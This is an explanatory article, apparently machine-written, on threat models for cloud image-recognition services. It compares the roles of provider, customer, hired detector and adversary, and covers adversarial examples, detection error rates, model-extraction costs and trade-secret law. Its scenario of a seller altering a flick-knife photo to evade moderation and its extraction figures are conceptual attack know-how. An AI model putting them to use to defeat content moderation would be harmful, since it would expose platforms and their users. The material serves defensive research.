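# Threat models for cloud image recognition: victim, detector and adversary roles under query-only access

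## Cloud image recognition and the terms of a threat model

Cloud image recognition is a paid service that identifies what a picture shows. A company, called the provider, trains a model and keeps it on its own servers. Other firms, called customers, pay a small fee per request to send it images over the internet, then act on the answers. The hidden model is called the target model. The service is a branch of machine learning as a service (MLaaS), which attracts clients because they can use machine learning without building their own predictive model, as He, Meng and colleagues noted in *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019).

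Image models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures changed so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong but the model returns a wrong label. Researchers have studied this weakness since the early 2010s. A customer that relies on the labels may publish pictures it meant to block, or block acceptable ones.

Whether someone can detect an altered image depends a good deal on how much of the recognition model they can see. The provider has the whole model and keeps it private as intellectual property. The customer, and any outside party it hires to look for altered images, can see the model's answers to queries and little else. Security researchers describe these differences in a threat model, which states what each party wants, knows and can do.

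### One picture through the service

Suppose an online marketplace checks its sellers' photographs before it shows them. When a seller uploads a picture, the marketplace's software forwards the file to the provider with the name of the feature it wants, such as labels or a check for explicit content. The provider accepts a wide range of files. Microsoft's Azure vision service, for example, accepts eight formats, in files under 20 megabytes, with dimensions from 50 × 50 to 16,000 × 16,000 pixels.

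Neural networks for images usually work at one or a few fixed sizes, so software has to decode and rescale an uploaded file before the model receives it. This preprocessing is invisible from outside. It changes the pixels the customer sent, and it may weaken or preserve an alteration made before upload.

The photograph then goes through a model or a chain of models. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, point out that a service for detecting violent or pornographic images usually combines a classifier with other steps, which may include object detection, image segmentation (sorting the pixels by the object they belong to) and, in complicated cases, human judgment. The service issues a warning when the model's output passes a threshold. On Azure, the customer can adjust that threshold for adult content. The provider returns the answer and adds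 the request to the bill, and the marketplace's software shows or holds the photograph.

### What comes back, and what it costs

Cloud image recognition services commonly return labels with some measure of confidence. Amazon's Rekognition returns a hierarchical list of labels with confidence scores, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*. Google's Cloud Vision returned a description and a score for each label when He and colleagues tabulated the commercial services. Microsoft's documentation lists tags drawn from thousands of objects, scenes and actions; box coordinates for each object found; full-sentence captions; and confidence scores for detected people and adult content.

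Prices are low and fall with volume. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists label detection at $1.00 per thousand images for the first million in a month and $0.80 per thousand for the next four million, with cheaper tiers beyond. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, as of September 2025, gave the first 1,000 label requests each month free, then charged $1.50 per thousand up to five million and $1.00 per thousand after that. A marketplace with 2.5 million photographs a month would therefore pay AWS $2,200 or Google about $3,750. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Azure AI Services*, the price list for its China cloud, set tagging at ¥6.36 per thousand for the first million. Li and colleagues recorded the same entry prices for Google and AWS in 2019, at $1.50 and $1 per thousand.

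All three providers charge by feature as well as by image. A single Azure call for tags, faces and adult content counts as three transactions, according to Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools*. Google, however, includes its explicit-content check free with a label request.

These prices help set the query budget, the number of requests a party can afford or is allowed. Li and colleagues needed a few thousand queries to produce a misclassified image, where earlier methods had used hundreds of thousands. At a tenth of a cent per query, that reduces the cost from a few hundred dollars to a few dollars. New AWS customers receive up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 label requests. Rate limits are less restrictive than one might expect. Microsoft allows 20 calls a minute on the free tier and 20 a second on the paid tier, or 1.7 million a day. It will raise the limit for a customer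 that gives a business reason.

Microsoft will retire Azure's Image Analysis, one of the three services, on September 25, 2028, after which calls will fail. It asked customers to have a migration plan by September 25, 2026. Support for older versions of the interface, 1.0 to 3.1, ended on September 13, 2026, according to *Computer Vision retires in September* (2026), a page by the consultancy Braintree. In March, AWS (2026) announced that it would close Rekognition's streaming-video and bulk-image features to new customers on April 30, and AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* records that a feature for tracking people through video ended in October 2025. But AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* lists no changes to the other features, and Rekognition is absent from AWS's *Services in Sunset*, which has entries as recent as September 29, 2026. Google was still selling Cloud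 Vision in January 2026, when it offered the service to British public bodies (Google Cloud, 2026).

Azure's retirement could change both the output customers receive and how much of the model they can inspect. Microsoft points customers with general image-analysis needs towards generative models, which write an answer to a prompt. A customer that moves to one may lose the fixed list of labels and scores on which much of the research on query-only defence relies. Microsoft also suggests SigLIP, a Google model with publicly released weights. A customer that ran SigLIP on its own machines could inspect the whole model and would no longer be limited to queries.

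### What counts as an adversarial example

The target model is a function F that maps an image x to a label F(x). Most classifiers first compute a probability for each of m classes, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and then return the class with the largest probability as the label. For a commercial service, it makes sense to define F as the whole process from uploaded file to returned label, including preprocessing, because outsiders cannot separate these steps.

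Let y be the true label of x. (He and colleagues use y for the prediction and y with a subscript t for the truth, a common source of confusion when one compares formulas.) An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

F(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d is a distance between images and ε the largest change allowed. One normally adds that F(x) = y. Without that condition, any picture the service already got wrong would qualify with no alteration at all. The definition covers untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. A targeted attack requires one particular wrong label and is harder to satisfy.

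Real services return a list of labels, so a threat model must define when "F(x′) ≠ y" holds. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the highest-ranked label differs from the correct one. A stricter definition requires the true label to rank below at least k others. Hierarchical lists complicate both definitions. If the service drops "spaniel" and keeps "dog", the customer must decide whether that is an error.

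The distance approximates how much a person would notice, and different distances measure different kinds of change. L0 counts the altered pixels. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value, so many small changes can count as much as one large one. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. If every colour value in a picture rises by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the L0 distance is as large as it can be because every pixel has changed, but the L∞ distance is only 8 and most people would see a slightly brighter photograph.

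Li and colleagues were unhappy with pixel counts for this reason. People can still recognise a politician in an image with many altered pixels, and a moderation service that misses the face has still failed. They added two measures of picture quality. Structural similarity compares the patterns in the two images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels, falls as the average squared change grows. Acceptable-looking images typically score between 20 and 40, and the brightened photograph above scores about 30. Some of the alterations they tested, such as turning a colour picture grey, would exceed any tight limit on L0 or L∞. A success rate for "adversarial examples" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance and ε the study used, or whether it set a limit at all.

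### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

A threat model specifies each party's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is the outcome the party wants. Knowledge covers what the party knows about the target model, the training data and the other parties, including whether a defence exists. Capabilities are the actions the party can take, such as altering a picture before it reaches the service or sending queries, and the number of queries it can send.

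In the threat model of Li et al., the adversary wants the top label to be wrong, knows nothing about the model or its training data, and can do what any paying client can, within a limited number of queries. He et al. similarly describe attacks by the attacker's capabilities, limitations and goal, and sort them into four families. Model extraction copies the model from its answers, and model inversion recovers information about the training data. Poisoning corrupts the training data. Adversarial attacks, the main concern here, change the input and leave the model as it is.

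Both papers describe the adversary in detail but say much less about the defender's position. This is natural if the defender owns the model, as most research on defences assumes. The omission matters in the cloud setting, where the defender may be the customer or an independent detector, meaning a party other than the provider or adversary that looks for adversarial images on the customer's behalf. Each has its own goals, and may have no more knowledge or capability than the adversary.

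Parties differ in how much they know about the target model, and a party in any row of this table can normally also obtain what is listed in the rows above it.

| Level of access | What the party obtains | Within query-only access? |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | The picture, with no answer from the target model | Below it: no queries |
| Hard label | The predicted class alone | Yes |
| Top few scores | Confidence values for the labels returned | Yes |
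| All probabilities | A value for every class, adding up to 1 | Yes, and this is the upper limit |
| Internal features | Numbers the model computes on the way to its answer | No |
| Gradients and weights | The exact effect of each pixel on each score, and the model's parameters | No |

Query-only access extends as far as all probabilities, which the service can return in answer to a request. Internal features and anything beyond them require the provider to give access to the inside of the model. "Black-box" is the usual name for query-only access and "white-box" for the bottom row. Li and colleagues define a white-box attacker as having the parameters, the training methods, the training data and the right to query, while their black-box attacker can only query. A party with internal features but no weights falls between the two, in a position authors often call grey-box.

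The commercial services are mostly in the third row. The difference between the third and fourth rows is larger than it looks. Probabilities add up to 1, so when one rises another must fall, and a single answer carries information about every class. Confidence scores need not be linked in this way. In Li and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's service returned one score between 0 and 100, from which a client could learn little about the other labels.

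Microsoft sells image embeddings, lists of numbers that place a picture in a space where similar pictures lie close together, for $0.10 per thousand. The embeddings and the tags come from separate products, and a customer has no assurance that the same model produces both. Although the embeddings look like internal features, it is safer to treat them as another model's output when studying why the tagging model gave a certain answer.

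### Detection methods and their error rates

A detection method is an algorithm that takes an image and either flags it as adversarial or passes it. It may examine the image alone or also use F's outputs for that image and variants of it. The method is distinct from the party that runs it.

Li and colleagues use "detector" for a model that finds the regions of an image worth labelling and names what is in them, and also for the moderation services built on such models. A "cloud-based detector" in their title is the system under attack, and it does not look for adversarial examples.

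Two rates describe how well a detection method works. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it flags. Most methods compute a suspicion score and flag images whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative alone. Researchers also have to decide whether an altered image that F still labels correctly counts as adversarial. Under the definition above it does not, though a customer might well want to know about a failed attempt.

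The false-positive rate tends to matter more than the true-positive rate in practice because adversarial images are presumably rare. Suppose the marketplace receives a million photographs a month, 100 of them adversarial, and runs a method with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The method will catch 95 of the adversarial photographs but also flag 9,999 non-adversarial ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct, and someone will have to review every flagged photograph or delay the sellers.

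A method that depends on extra queries also increases the provider's bill. If it sends ten altered copies of every photograph along with the original, the marketplace makes 11 million requests instead of one million, and its monthly charge at AWS's rates rises from $1,000 to $7,800.

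## Who is the victim, who detects and who attacks

The marketplace is the victim in the main case because it pays for those extra requests and bears the loss if an altered photograph gets through, although the model that made the mistake belongs to the provider. An adversary supplies the altered photograph, and an independent detector tries to catch it. Descriptions of the threat often leave out the provider, which is a fourth party, or treat it and the detector as one.

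No published threat model appears to divide the roles under exactly these names. The division combines positions that several papers describe separately, and the closest single match comes from outside cloud computing. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) describes a company that ships a neural network as a compiled program on a small device, for example in a car's camera system. The company withholds the model's internals to protect its intellectual property, and the buyer can expect no further cooperation, so the buyer has to defend itself against altered inputs without seeing inside the model.

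The buyer, however, owns the device. Paul and Zuzak measured the chip's power consumption while the model ran and compared it with a baseline from ordinary inputs. In 318,400 tests, their method missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms. The roles carry over to the cloud, but a marketplace could not use this method because it cannot attach a resistor to a server in Amazon's data centre. The buyer in their study is both victim and detector. The marketplace could also be both if it ran a detection method itself. If it hired a specialist instead, the detector would be a separate party with its own interests.

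### One altered photograph, four parties

Suppose the marketplace bans flick knives. A seller alters a photograph of one so that a person still sees a flick knife but the cloud service returns "bottle opener". The detection company has to flag the photograph before the marketplace's software publishes the listing, which would otherwise happen within seconds.

The marketplace wants to show permitted goods promptly and hold back banned ones. It sees the photograph, the seller's account, and the labels and scores that the provider returns. It can show the photograph, hold it or pass it to a person. If it misses a flick knife, the knife goes on sale, and the marketplace has to answer to buyers and possibly to the police. Honest sellers lose business if it is too cautious. An employee would recognise the knife at a glance, but nobody looks at most of the photographs.

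The detector wants to flag the altered photograph and as few others as possible. It sees the picture, the provider's answer if the marketplace passes it on, and the answers to any further queries it can afford. It cannot change the model. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes almost this position for speech models. Its defender is an external auditor who has no privileged access to the provider, receives only the predicted class for each query and must take the model as it is. That auditor is looking for backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model, but one looking for adversarial images would have the same access. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which deals with altered text, adds the restrictions that the detector has no labelled adversarial examples to learn from and may send very few queries. Both restrictions seem realistic for a hired firm that will see few confirmed attacks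 and pays for every request.

A detection failure harms the detection company less than it harms the marketplace. The company may lose a client over a missed knife, but perhaps only weeks later when a buyer complains, and many misses will never be discovered. False alarms are noticed the same day because someone has to review them. The company therefore has some reason to flag too few images. The marketplace cannot easily check for this because it does not know how many altered photographs it received. It could test the detector by secretly including images that it has altered itself.

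The detector's task also differs from what the marketplace needs. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) excludes ordinary mistakes from its detector's scope, so the detector has not failed if it misses the model's error on an unaltered picture. But a knife that the service misread by accident would harm the marketplace just as much as one misread because of an attack, and a contract that promises to catch "adversarial images" does not cover that loss.

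The seller wants the listing to go live. They have the original photograph and can see whether the listing appears. They can alter the picture, upload it, open another account and try again. If they can work out which provider the marketplace uses, they can also become a paying client and query the service directly. If they fail, they lose a listing and perhaps an account, both of which they can probably replace easily.

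Kiani and colleagues give their adversary two objectives, a wrong label from the classifier and a pass from the detector. The seller needs a slightly different pair. Let B be the set of labels the marketplace bans, and let D be the detector, which returns 1 for an image it flags and 0 otherwise. The photograph's true label y is in B, and the seller succeeds if

F(x′) ∉ B and D(x′, F(x′)) = 0.

The seller needs the service to return a label outside B, the set of labels that make the marketplace hold a photograph. If the service calls the flick knife a handgun, F(x′) ≠ y holds, but the marketplace still holds the photograph. Any label outside B would do, such as "bottle opener" or "pen". The seller's task is therefore harder than an untargeted attack and, unless B covers nearly every label, easier than a targeted one. A success rate measured for either kind of attack is only a rough guide to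 the marketplace's risk.

Researchers place the adversary at different points. Kiani and colleagues assume a legitimate user of the classifier. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, describe an attacker who intercepts the input on its way to the classifier and decides whether to change it. The seller is a user of the marketplace and has no account with the provider unless it opens one. It does not need to intercept anything because the picture is its own. Encrypting the connection between marketplace and provider would therefore stop an interceptor, but not a seller who altered the photograph before uploading it.

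The provider wants to sell answers and keep its model private. It can inspect the model and see every query, but it does not know what the marketplace bans or does with the answers, or which seller sent each picture. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume in *D-ADD* that a defender on the provider's side knows which account submitted each query. Here, that account belongs to the marketplace, which uses it to submit photographs from thousands of sellers.

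Only the provider can retrain the model or build a detector into it. If it does neither, it still earns a tenth of a cent for each image the model mislabels. Repeated mistakes might drive customers away, although a competitor's model may be no better.

Researchers often test a defence against an adversary with direct access to the model and no limit on queries. This is a sensible way to find the defence's weaknesses, but it leaves out the provider and the rest of the system around the model, including the business that acts on the labels. Only an attacker and a model remain, and the defender is whoever can modify the model.

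### Who trusts whom

The marketplace trusts the provider to run the model it advertises and return its answers unchanged, and the detector relies on the same assumption. *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (2023) drops this assumption and lets the adversary alter the input, the model's weights or the prediction itself. The marketplace could not tell from a single answer which of these had been altered, or whether the model had made an honest mistake, because in each case it would receive "bottle opener" for a picture of a knife.

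The marketplace must also trust the detector with its sellers' photographs and, in effect, with the power to delay their listings. The detector needs the exact file that the marketplace sent to the provider. If the marketplace shrinks uploads before forwarding them, the original may produce different results from the smaller copy the provider received.

The provider trusts neither the detector nor the attacker with the model's internals. It may not know that the detector exists, since the detector can send its queries through the marketplace's account. If the provider notices these queries, it may mistake the detector for an attacker, because a detection method that compares the service's answers for several slightly altered copies of a picture produces traffic much like that of an attacker searching for an alteration that fools the model.

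Outside firms sometimes get more than query access. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (2026), on protecting hidden watermarks in images, includes a scenario in which the defender is a security company separate from the model owner. The owner grants it "limited trust", which means it can access everything in the decoder, the network that reads the watermark, but may not modify the original. The company could therefore inspect gradients and internal features. By contrast, *DAVSP* (2025), on models that take pictures and text together, gives full access to a defender who developed the model and query-only access to a third-party service provider. The third party prepares its defence on a surrogate model, a fully visible stand-in, and transfers it to the hidden model.

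Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, also confine the defender to queries, because model owners may be unwilling to share parameters and training data. Yet they give the attacker, a "malicious third party", the model's structure, parameters and training data. A defence that withstands this attacker should cope with weaker ones, but the assumption is odd for the marketplace. The seller would know far more about the model than the company hired to catch the seller, which would presumably require a leak or an accomplice at the provider. Paul and Zuzak do explain where their attacker's knowledge comes from. The attacker may own the model, collude with its owner, or train a surrogate from the device's answers.

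### Where the detector sits

The detection company could examine the knife photograph before the marketplace calls the provider, when it has only the picture to work with. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) presents a detector that could work this way. It breaks the image into components that separate adversarial changes more clearly from the original content, turns these into features, and uses a trained classifier to decide whether the image is clean. A secret key controls the decomposition, which makes it harder for an adversary to anticipate. The service can refuse any image the detector flags.

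Detection at this point needs no queries, so the marketplace avoids the provider's fee on every photograph it holds back. But the detector does not have the service's label, so it cannot distinguish alterations that would fool the service from those that would fail.

Software in the same position can clean the picture instead of judging it. *PuriDefense* (2024) describes an attack on Google's label detection, limited to 2,500 queries and shown on one example image. Without protection, the attack produced an almost imperceptible alteration. When a purification step in front of the service tried to remove adversarial changes, the attack found no subtle alteration that worked, though a single image is weak evidence. Even if purification worked reliably, the marketplace would receive the label "knife" without learning that the seller had tried to disguise it, so it would have no reason to check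 the seller's other listings.

A detector can also run in parallel with the image classifier. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), the detector receives copies of the feature maps (the internal features described earlier) from several hidden layers and alerts the application's administrator if it finds an adversarial change. A provider could install this detector, but a hired detector could not work this way because the feature maps never leave the provider's servers. During the call, a hired detector can only run its own examination in parallel, which saves some time. If the provider takes half a second and the detector two seconds, the marketplace waits two seconds instead of two and a half.

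The same work assumes that attackers generally cannot see the detector's results and so have little chance of copying it. This is only partly true of the marketplace, because the seller sees whether its listing appears and learns a little from each attempt. The seller would learn more if the marketplace explained whether the label or the detector had caused the delay, so the marketplace has good reason not to disclose this.

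After the call, the detector has both the picture and the label and can check whether they match. Kiani and colleagues' method, Argos, does this by keeping some rows of pixels and using a generative model to fill in others to suit the label, then repeating the process for different parts of the picture. If the label is right, the redrawn versions resemble the original. If it is wrong, they tend to differ from the original and from one another. In one of their examples, the classifier had labelled a "go straight" traffic sign "go straight or turn right", and the redrawn picture looked like a blend of the two signs. A flick knife redrawn as a bottle opener should probably look like a similar blend.

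Argos looks well suited to a hired detector in one respect, since its check uses only an image and a label. But Kiani and colleagues give their detector full knowledge of the classifier and full access to its training data, from which the generative model learns how each class should look. The detection company would have to substitute its own pictures, such as past listings, and it is hard to guess how much accuracy it would lose.

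Detection after the call also cannot stop a listing from being published unless the marketplace waits for the result. Once the software has published the listing, a flag can only prompt someone to take it down. The marketplace therefore has to treat every label as provisional until the detector returns a result, even though the great majority of photographs are unaltered.

It must also decide what to do with a flagged image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) has the system refuse the input, without returning a label or trying to recover the original picture. Its example is a gate that admits people by face or voice, where refusal is a safe default, although it may keep out someone who is entitled to enter. The equivalent for the marketplace is to hold the photograph until a person has reviewed it. The paper's defender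 owns the model and can inspect all of it, even though outside users may not.

A detector can run on the client's machine and still protect the provider from that client. *MLCapsule* (2018) runs the provider's model in a protected environment on the client's machine, along with a detector that looks for queries meant to uncover the model's design. When the detector finds such a query, it immediately cuts off the service. The check adds 0.832 milliseconds per image.

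### How other threat models assign the roles

In model extraction, the provider is the victim and a customer is the adversary. Mei and colleagues say the provider could lose profit, fair competition and confidentiality. Their defender sees account details and the features that the model computes for each image. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) combines the victim and detector roles more fully by having the provider's own security team monitor each user's queries.

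Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, put a defender between the cloud provider and its clients, the same position as the marketplace's hired detector. They assume that this defender knows the private training data and can read the model's feature maps, and their method depends on both. The term "intermediary" therefore describes only the defender's place in the flow of queries, not what it may see.

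Yao and colleagues also separate the developer who trains the model from the company that hosts it. In the marketplace example, one company does both. When they are different companies, their interests can conflict. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026), a model owner hands its model to a hosting company and wants to know whether the company has modified it. The owner knows the original model completely but sees only the top label from the version that is running. *PublicCheck* (2022) suggests that a dishonest host may save money by running a compressed, less accurate model. It also distinguishes checks that only the developer can make from public checks, which a marketplace could also make.

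Backdoor research sometimes treats the platform as the adversary. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) considers a user who lacks the resources to train a model and sends the work to a platform that an adversary controls or can reach. The defender then has the trained model itself and a small set of clean images. In *Serdab* (2020), the hosting company wants to steal footage from a customer's home cameras while returning correct answers, so a detector that looks for wrong labels would miss the theft.

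*Catch-Only-One* (2025) reverses the roles most completely. An image owner alters images so that only an authorised model can read them. The party altering the images is therefore the defender, and the operator of an unauthorised model is the adversary.

| Threat model | Who is harmed, and how | Who defends, and what it sees | Who attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace example | The customer, by acting on a wrong label | A hired detector: pictures and answers | A seller who supplies the picture |
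| Paul and Zuzak | The device's user, by a wrong label | The same user: inputs, outputs and power consumption | A software-only attacker, possibly the model's owner |
| Kiani and colleagues | The classifier's owner, by a wrong label | A detector with the whole model and its training data | A legitimate user |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Whoever relies on the model, by a wrong label | A third party: answers to queries | A third party that knows the whole model |
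| Mei and colleagues | The provider, by the copying of its model | The provider's side: accounts and internal features | A registered user |
| Yao and colleagues | The model's developer and host, by copying | An intermediary: queries, training data and feature maps | One client, or several working together |
| Xu and colleagues | The user who outsourced training, by a backdoor | A defender with the trained model and some clean pictures | Someone who controls or can reach the platform |
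| Wang and colleagues | Users of a speech model, by a backdoor | An external auditor: hard labels | Whoever planted the backdoor |
| *The Fingerprinting Paradox* | The model's owner and users, by an unauthorised change | The owner or a trusted auditor: top labels | The hosting company |
| *Serdab* | The customer, by the theft of its images | Protected hardware that shields the images | The hosting company |

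### When the "victim" is a model

Many of these papers call the model the "victim". Kiani and colleagues use "victim DNN" (a deep neural network) for a model that the adversary misleads, Yao and colleagues use "victim model" for one that the adversary copies, and Xu and colleagues use it for one that may contain a backdoor. *RTD-Guard* also uses "victim model", although its detector cannot see the model's internals and is in much the same position as the marketplace's detector. A model has no interests of its own, so the reader still has to find out who is harmed and what that party knows.

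The more immediate risk is misjudging what the defender knows. The "victim system" that Argos protects is the classifier and an optional detector, though a marketplace manager might reasonably take the term to mean a business like their own. Unlike the marketplace, whoever runs that system can look inside the model. The manager cannot infer from a detection rate obtained with the model's training data what a hired firm could achieve without that data.

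An explicit list of what the defender knows can also mislead. Granese and colleagues say that their defender has no access to the classifier or to data, only to ready-made detectors from a third party, which sounds stricter than query-only access. But in their formulas, each detector takes as input the classifier's logits, the raw scores for every class before the model converts them into probabilities. A commercial service that returns a few labels with confidence values does not supply logits, so the marketplace's detector could not use the method as written, even though on paper it has more access than Granese and colleagues' defender.

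The losses also differ. Someone who copies the provider's model may receive only correct answers, and the marketplace is no worse off. If the seller's photo of a knife gets past the check, the provider still has its fee and its model is still private. A detector that prevents one loss may do little to prevent the other. Yao and colleagues needed 50 queries to raise an alarm about the copying of a traffic-sign model, with an average confidence of 96.08%. That is quick if the thief needs thousands of answers, but the marketplace has to decide about a single photo, which may be the only one the seller ever uploads.

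Protecting one victim can even harm the other. When Mei and colleagues' method attributes a query to a malicious user, it returns a random label to spoil the copy that user is training. They report little interference with ordinary users. But their method assumes that ordinary users' pictures resemble the training data more closely than a thief's do, which may not be true of a marketplace full of amateur photographs of unusual objects. If the provider mistook the marketplace for a thief, it would send random labels to a paying customer that uses them to decide which listings to publish or block. The detection company might receive them too, and would have no obvious way to tell them from the effects of an attack.

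One seller can also have two victims. Mei et al. and Yao et al. both point out that a copied model can help someone prepare adversarial examples against the original. A seller who does this wrongs the provider by copying its model, then harms the marketplace with the altered photograph. If the seller queries the model from its own account with the provider, the queries never reach the marketplace or its detector. The provider does see them, but it has no easy way to connect them with a picture of a knife that arrives weeks later under the marketplace's name.

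## Why intellectual property keeps the detector outside the model

The provider gives the marketplace's detector and the seller with the flick knife the same access, although they work toward opposite outcomes. Both can pay to query the model, but neither can inspect it. The usual explanation is that the provider is protecting its intellectual property. Most of that explanation is sound, but a reason to hide a model from the public does not necessarily justify hiding it from everyone.

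### From training costs to the query interface

A provider has to collect and label pictures, pay for computing time and adjust the model until it works well. *CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2020) gives this effort as one reason providers keep their models closed. The provider earns the money back in very small amounts. If a model cost $5 million to build and each image brought in a tenth of a cent, the provider would have to sell labels for five billion images to recover that sum, not counting the cost of servers.

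A copy of the model would threaten this income. Whoever held it could label pictures for free, or charge less than the provider because they had no training costs to recover. *MLCapsule* distinguishes losing the intellectual property from losing the fees. A customer who received the model could study its parameters, but even one who learned nothing about them could run the model as often as they liked without paying.

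So the provider sells only the model's answers to queries. The detection company signs up like any other customer, and the provider can't easily check how the company will use them. If the interface returned gradients to honest defenders, it would also return them to anyone who claimed to be a defender.

Privacy is a separate obstacle. Yu and colleagues point out that training data may contain information about individuals that the law forbids the provider to disclose. A promise not to compete with the provider would not give a detection company the right to see that data.

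### How defence researchers state the restriction

Researchers who design defences for outsiders usually assume query-only access. In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022) write that companies protect a model's architecture, weights and training details by giving users only an interface, and may withhold the training data because it is proprietary or sensitive. Li and colleagues, whose universal defence for black-box models also uses only queries, cite owners' privacy and security concerns.

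*TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to find backdoors. It assumes that the user sees only a model's output probabilities, so that the method will still work for someone with black-box access "because of privacy or patent regulations". The paper does not name these regulations, and the restriction does not fit all of its own scenario, because the user may have downloaded the network from its developer and would then have the weights on their machine.

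Nayak and colleagues and Li and colleagues both get around the restriction by training a surrogate on the target model's outputs. Nayak and colleagues call this model stealing and say they do it to protect the target. Since the provider hides its model to prevent copying, this approach raises the question of what an outside defender may legally do.

### What the law protects

Trade secrecy fits a hidden model best. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, summarises the three conditions that EU Directive 2016/943 sets for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US definition, in section 1839 of Title 18 of the US Code, similarly requires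 that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that it derives economic value from the fact that others do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means.

A recognition model's weights should easily meet both definitions. The requirement of reasonable steps also gives the provider a legal reason to be careful about sharing them. If it sent its weights to any company that claimed to detect altered images, a court might conclude that it had stopped treating them as a secret. But businesses routinely share trade secrets under confidentiality agreements, and a provider that insisted on one would normally keep its protection.

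Trade secrecy also gives the provider no monopoly on what its model can do. IPPT's web page *Article 3*, which reproduces the relevant part of the Directive, lists lawful ways to acquire a secret, including independent discovery and "observation, study, disassembly or testing of a product or object" that is publicly available, or that the tester lawfully possesses with no duty to limit what they learn. US law likewise does not treat reverse engineering in itself as an improper means of acquiring a secret.

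How this applies to a cloud service is less clear. Anyone can buy the model's answers, but no customer possesses the model itself. A court would have to decide whether a program on somebody else's computers counts as a product that the public can test. The customer has also accepted a contract, which may create the kind of duty the Directive mentions.

For the detection company, the contract probably matters more than the statutes. Cloud contracts commonly forbid reverse engineering, and terms for AI services often forbid customers to use the answers to build a competing service. Some also restrict security testing. The exact wording varies, and so does the risk attached to different kinds of probing:

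- Sending a seller's photograph and reading the label is what the service is for.
- Sending several slightly altered copies and comparing the answers is unusual, but the detector is still using labels to judge a picture. A ban on reverse engineering would cover this only on a broad reading.
- Training a surrogate comes much closer to a breach, because the detector is deliberately reproducing the model's behaviour. If the surrogate only helps to flag altered pictures, the detection company can argue that it does not compete with the provider. That argument fails once the marketplace uses the surrogate to replace paid calls.
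- Submitting adversarial images that the detection company made itself, to find out whether its method catches them, could look like an attack on the service. The company would be wise to get written permission.

If the detector sends its queries through the marketplace's account, the provider could suspend that account over something the detection company did, and the marketplace would lose its labels altogether.

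Copyright and patents explain much less. Copyright protects the provider's program code, but whether it covers the weights is unsettled, since a training procedure sets them rather than a person. A surrogate trained on the model's answers copies neither the code nor the weights. Patents work against secrecy, because an inventor receives exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention. A provider with a patent on its method could sue a rival who used it, even though anyone could read how it worked. The provider might have to keep the method secret before filing, since early disclosure can make it unpatentable, but this is weak support for the "patent regulations" that Guo and colleagues cite.

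### Is the fear of copying justified?

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed early on that model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers, could cost very little. They trained models in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML, then copied them through the paid interface. The quickest copy, of an Amazon model for handwritten digits, took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The slowest, of a BigML decision tree, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes, and would have cost between 40 cents and $20 at BigML's prices. The copies matched their targets on every input tested.

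These models were simple and returned precise confidence scores. A logistic regression with d input features, for example, has d + 1 unknowns, one weight per feature plus a constant. Each score gives one equation in those unknowns, so about d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. Without the scores, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched several types of model on more than 99% of inputs.

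Nobody could solve for the millions of weights in an image network with a few thousand answers. Yu and colleagues instead started from public networks that could already recognise images and retrained them on answers from commercial platforms. These are the results of their own method at its largest budget:

| Target model | Labels | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
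| Microsoft, traffic signs | 43 | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.93% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 102 | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.69% | 88.14% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 2 | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.10% | 91.60% |
| Face++, facial emotions | 7 | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.10% | 70.76% |

Yu and colleagues had trained the two Microsoft models themselves on public datasets, so only the Clarifai and Face++ results concern models that a company had built and was selling. The Clarifai service is the closest to the marketplace's because it moderates pictures. But it only labeled pictures as offensive or inoffensive, and the test set contained only about 1,000 images. Copying it is a much smaller task than copying a service that tags thousands of objects.

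More recent work on foundation models changes both sides of this comparison. These are large models pre-trained on broad data, which companies then adapt to particular tasks. A company that builds its service on a public foundation model saves a great deal of training, but a thief can start from the same model. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) allowed the thief 5,000 queries, which would cost $5 at AWS's rates. The thief sent ordinary photographs from a public collection and received only hard labels.

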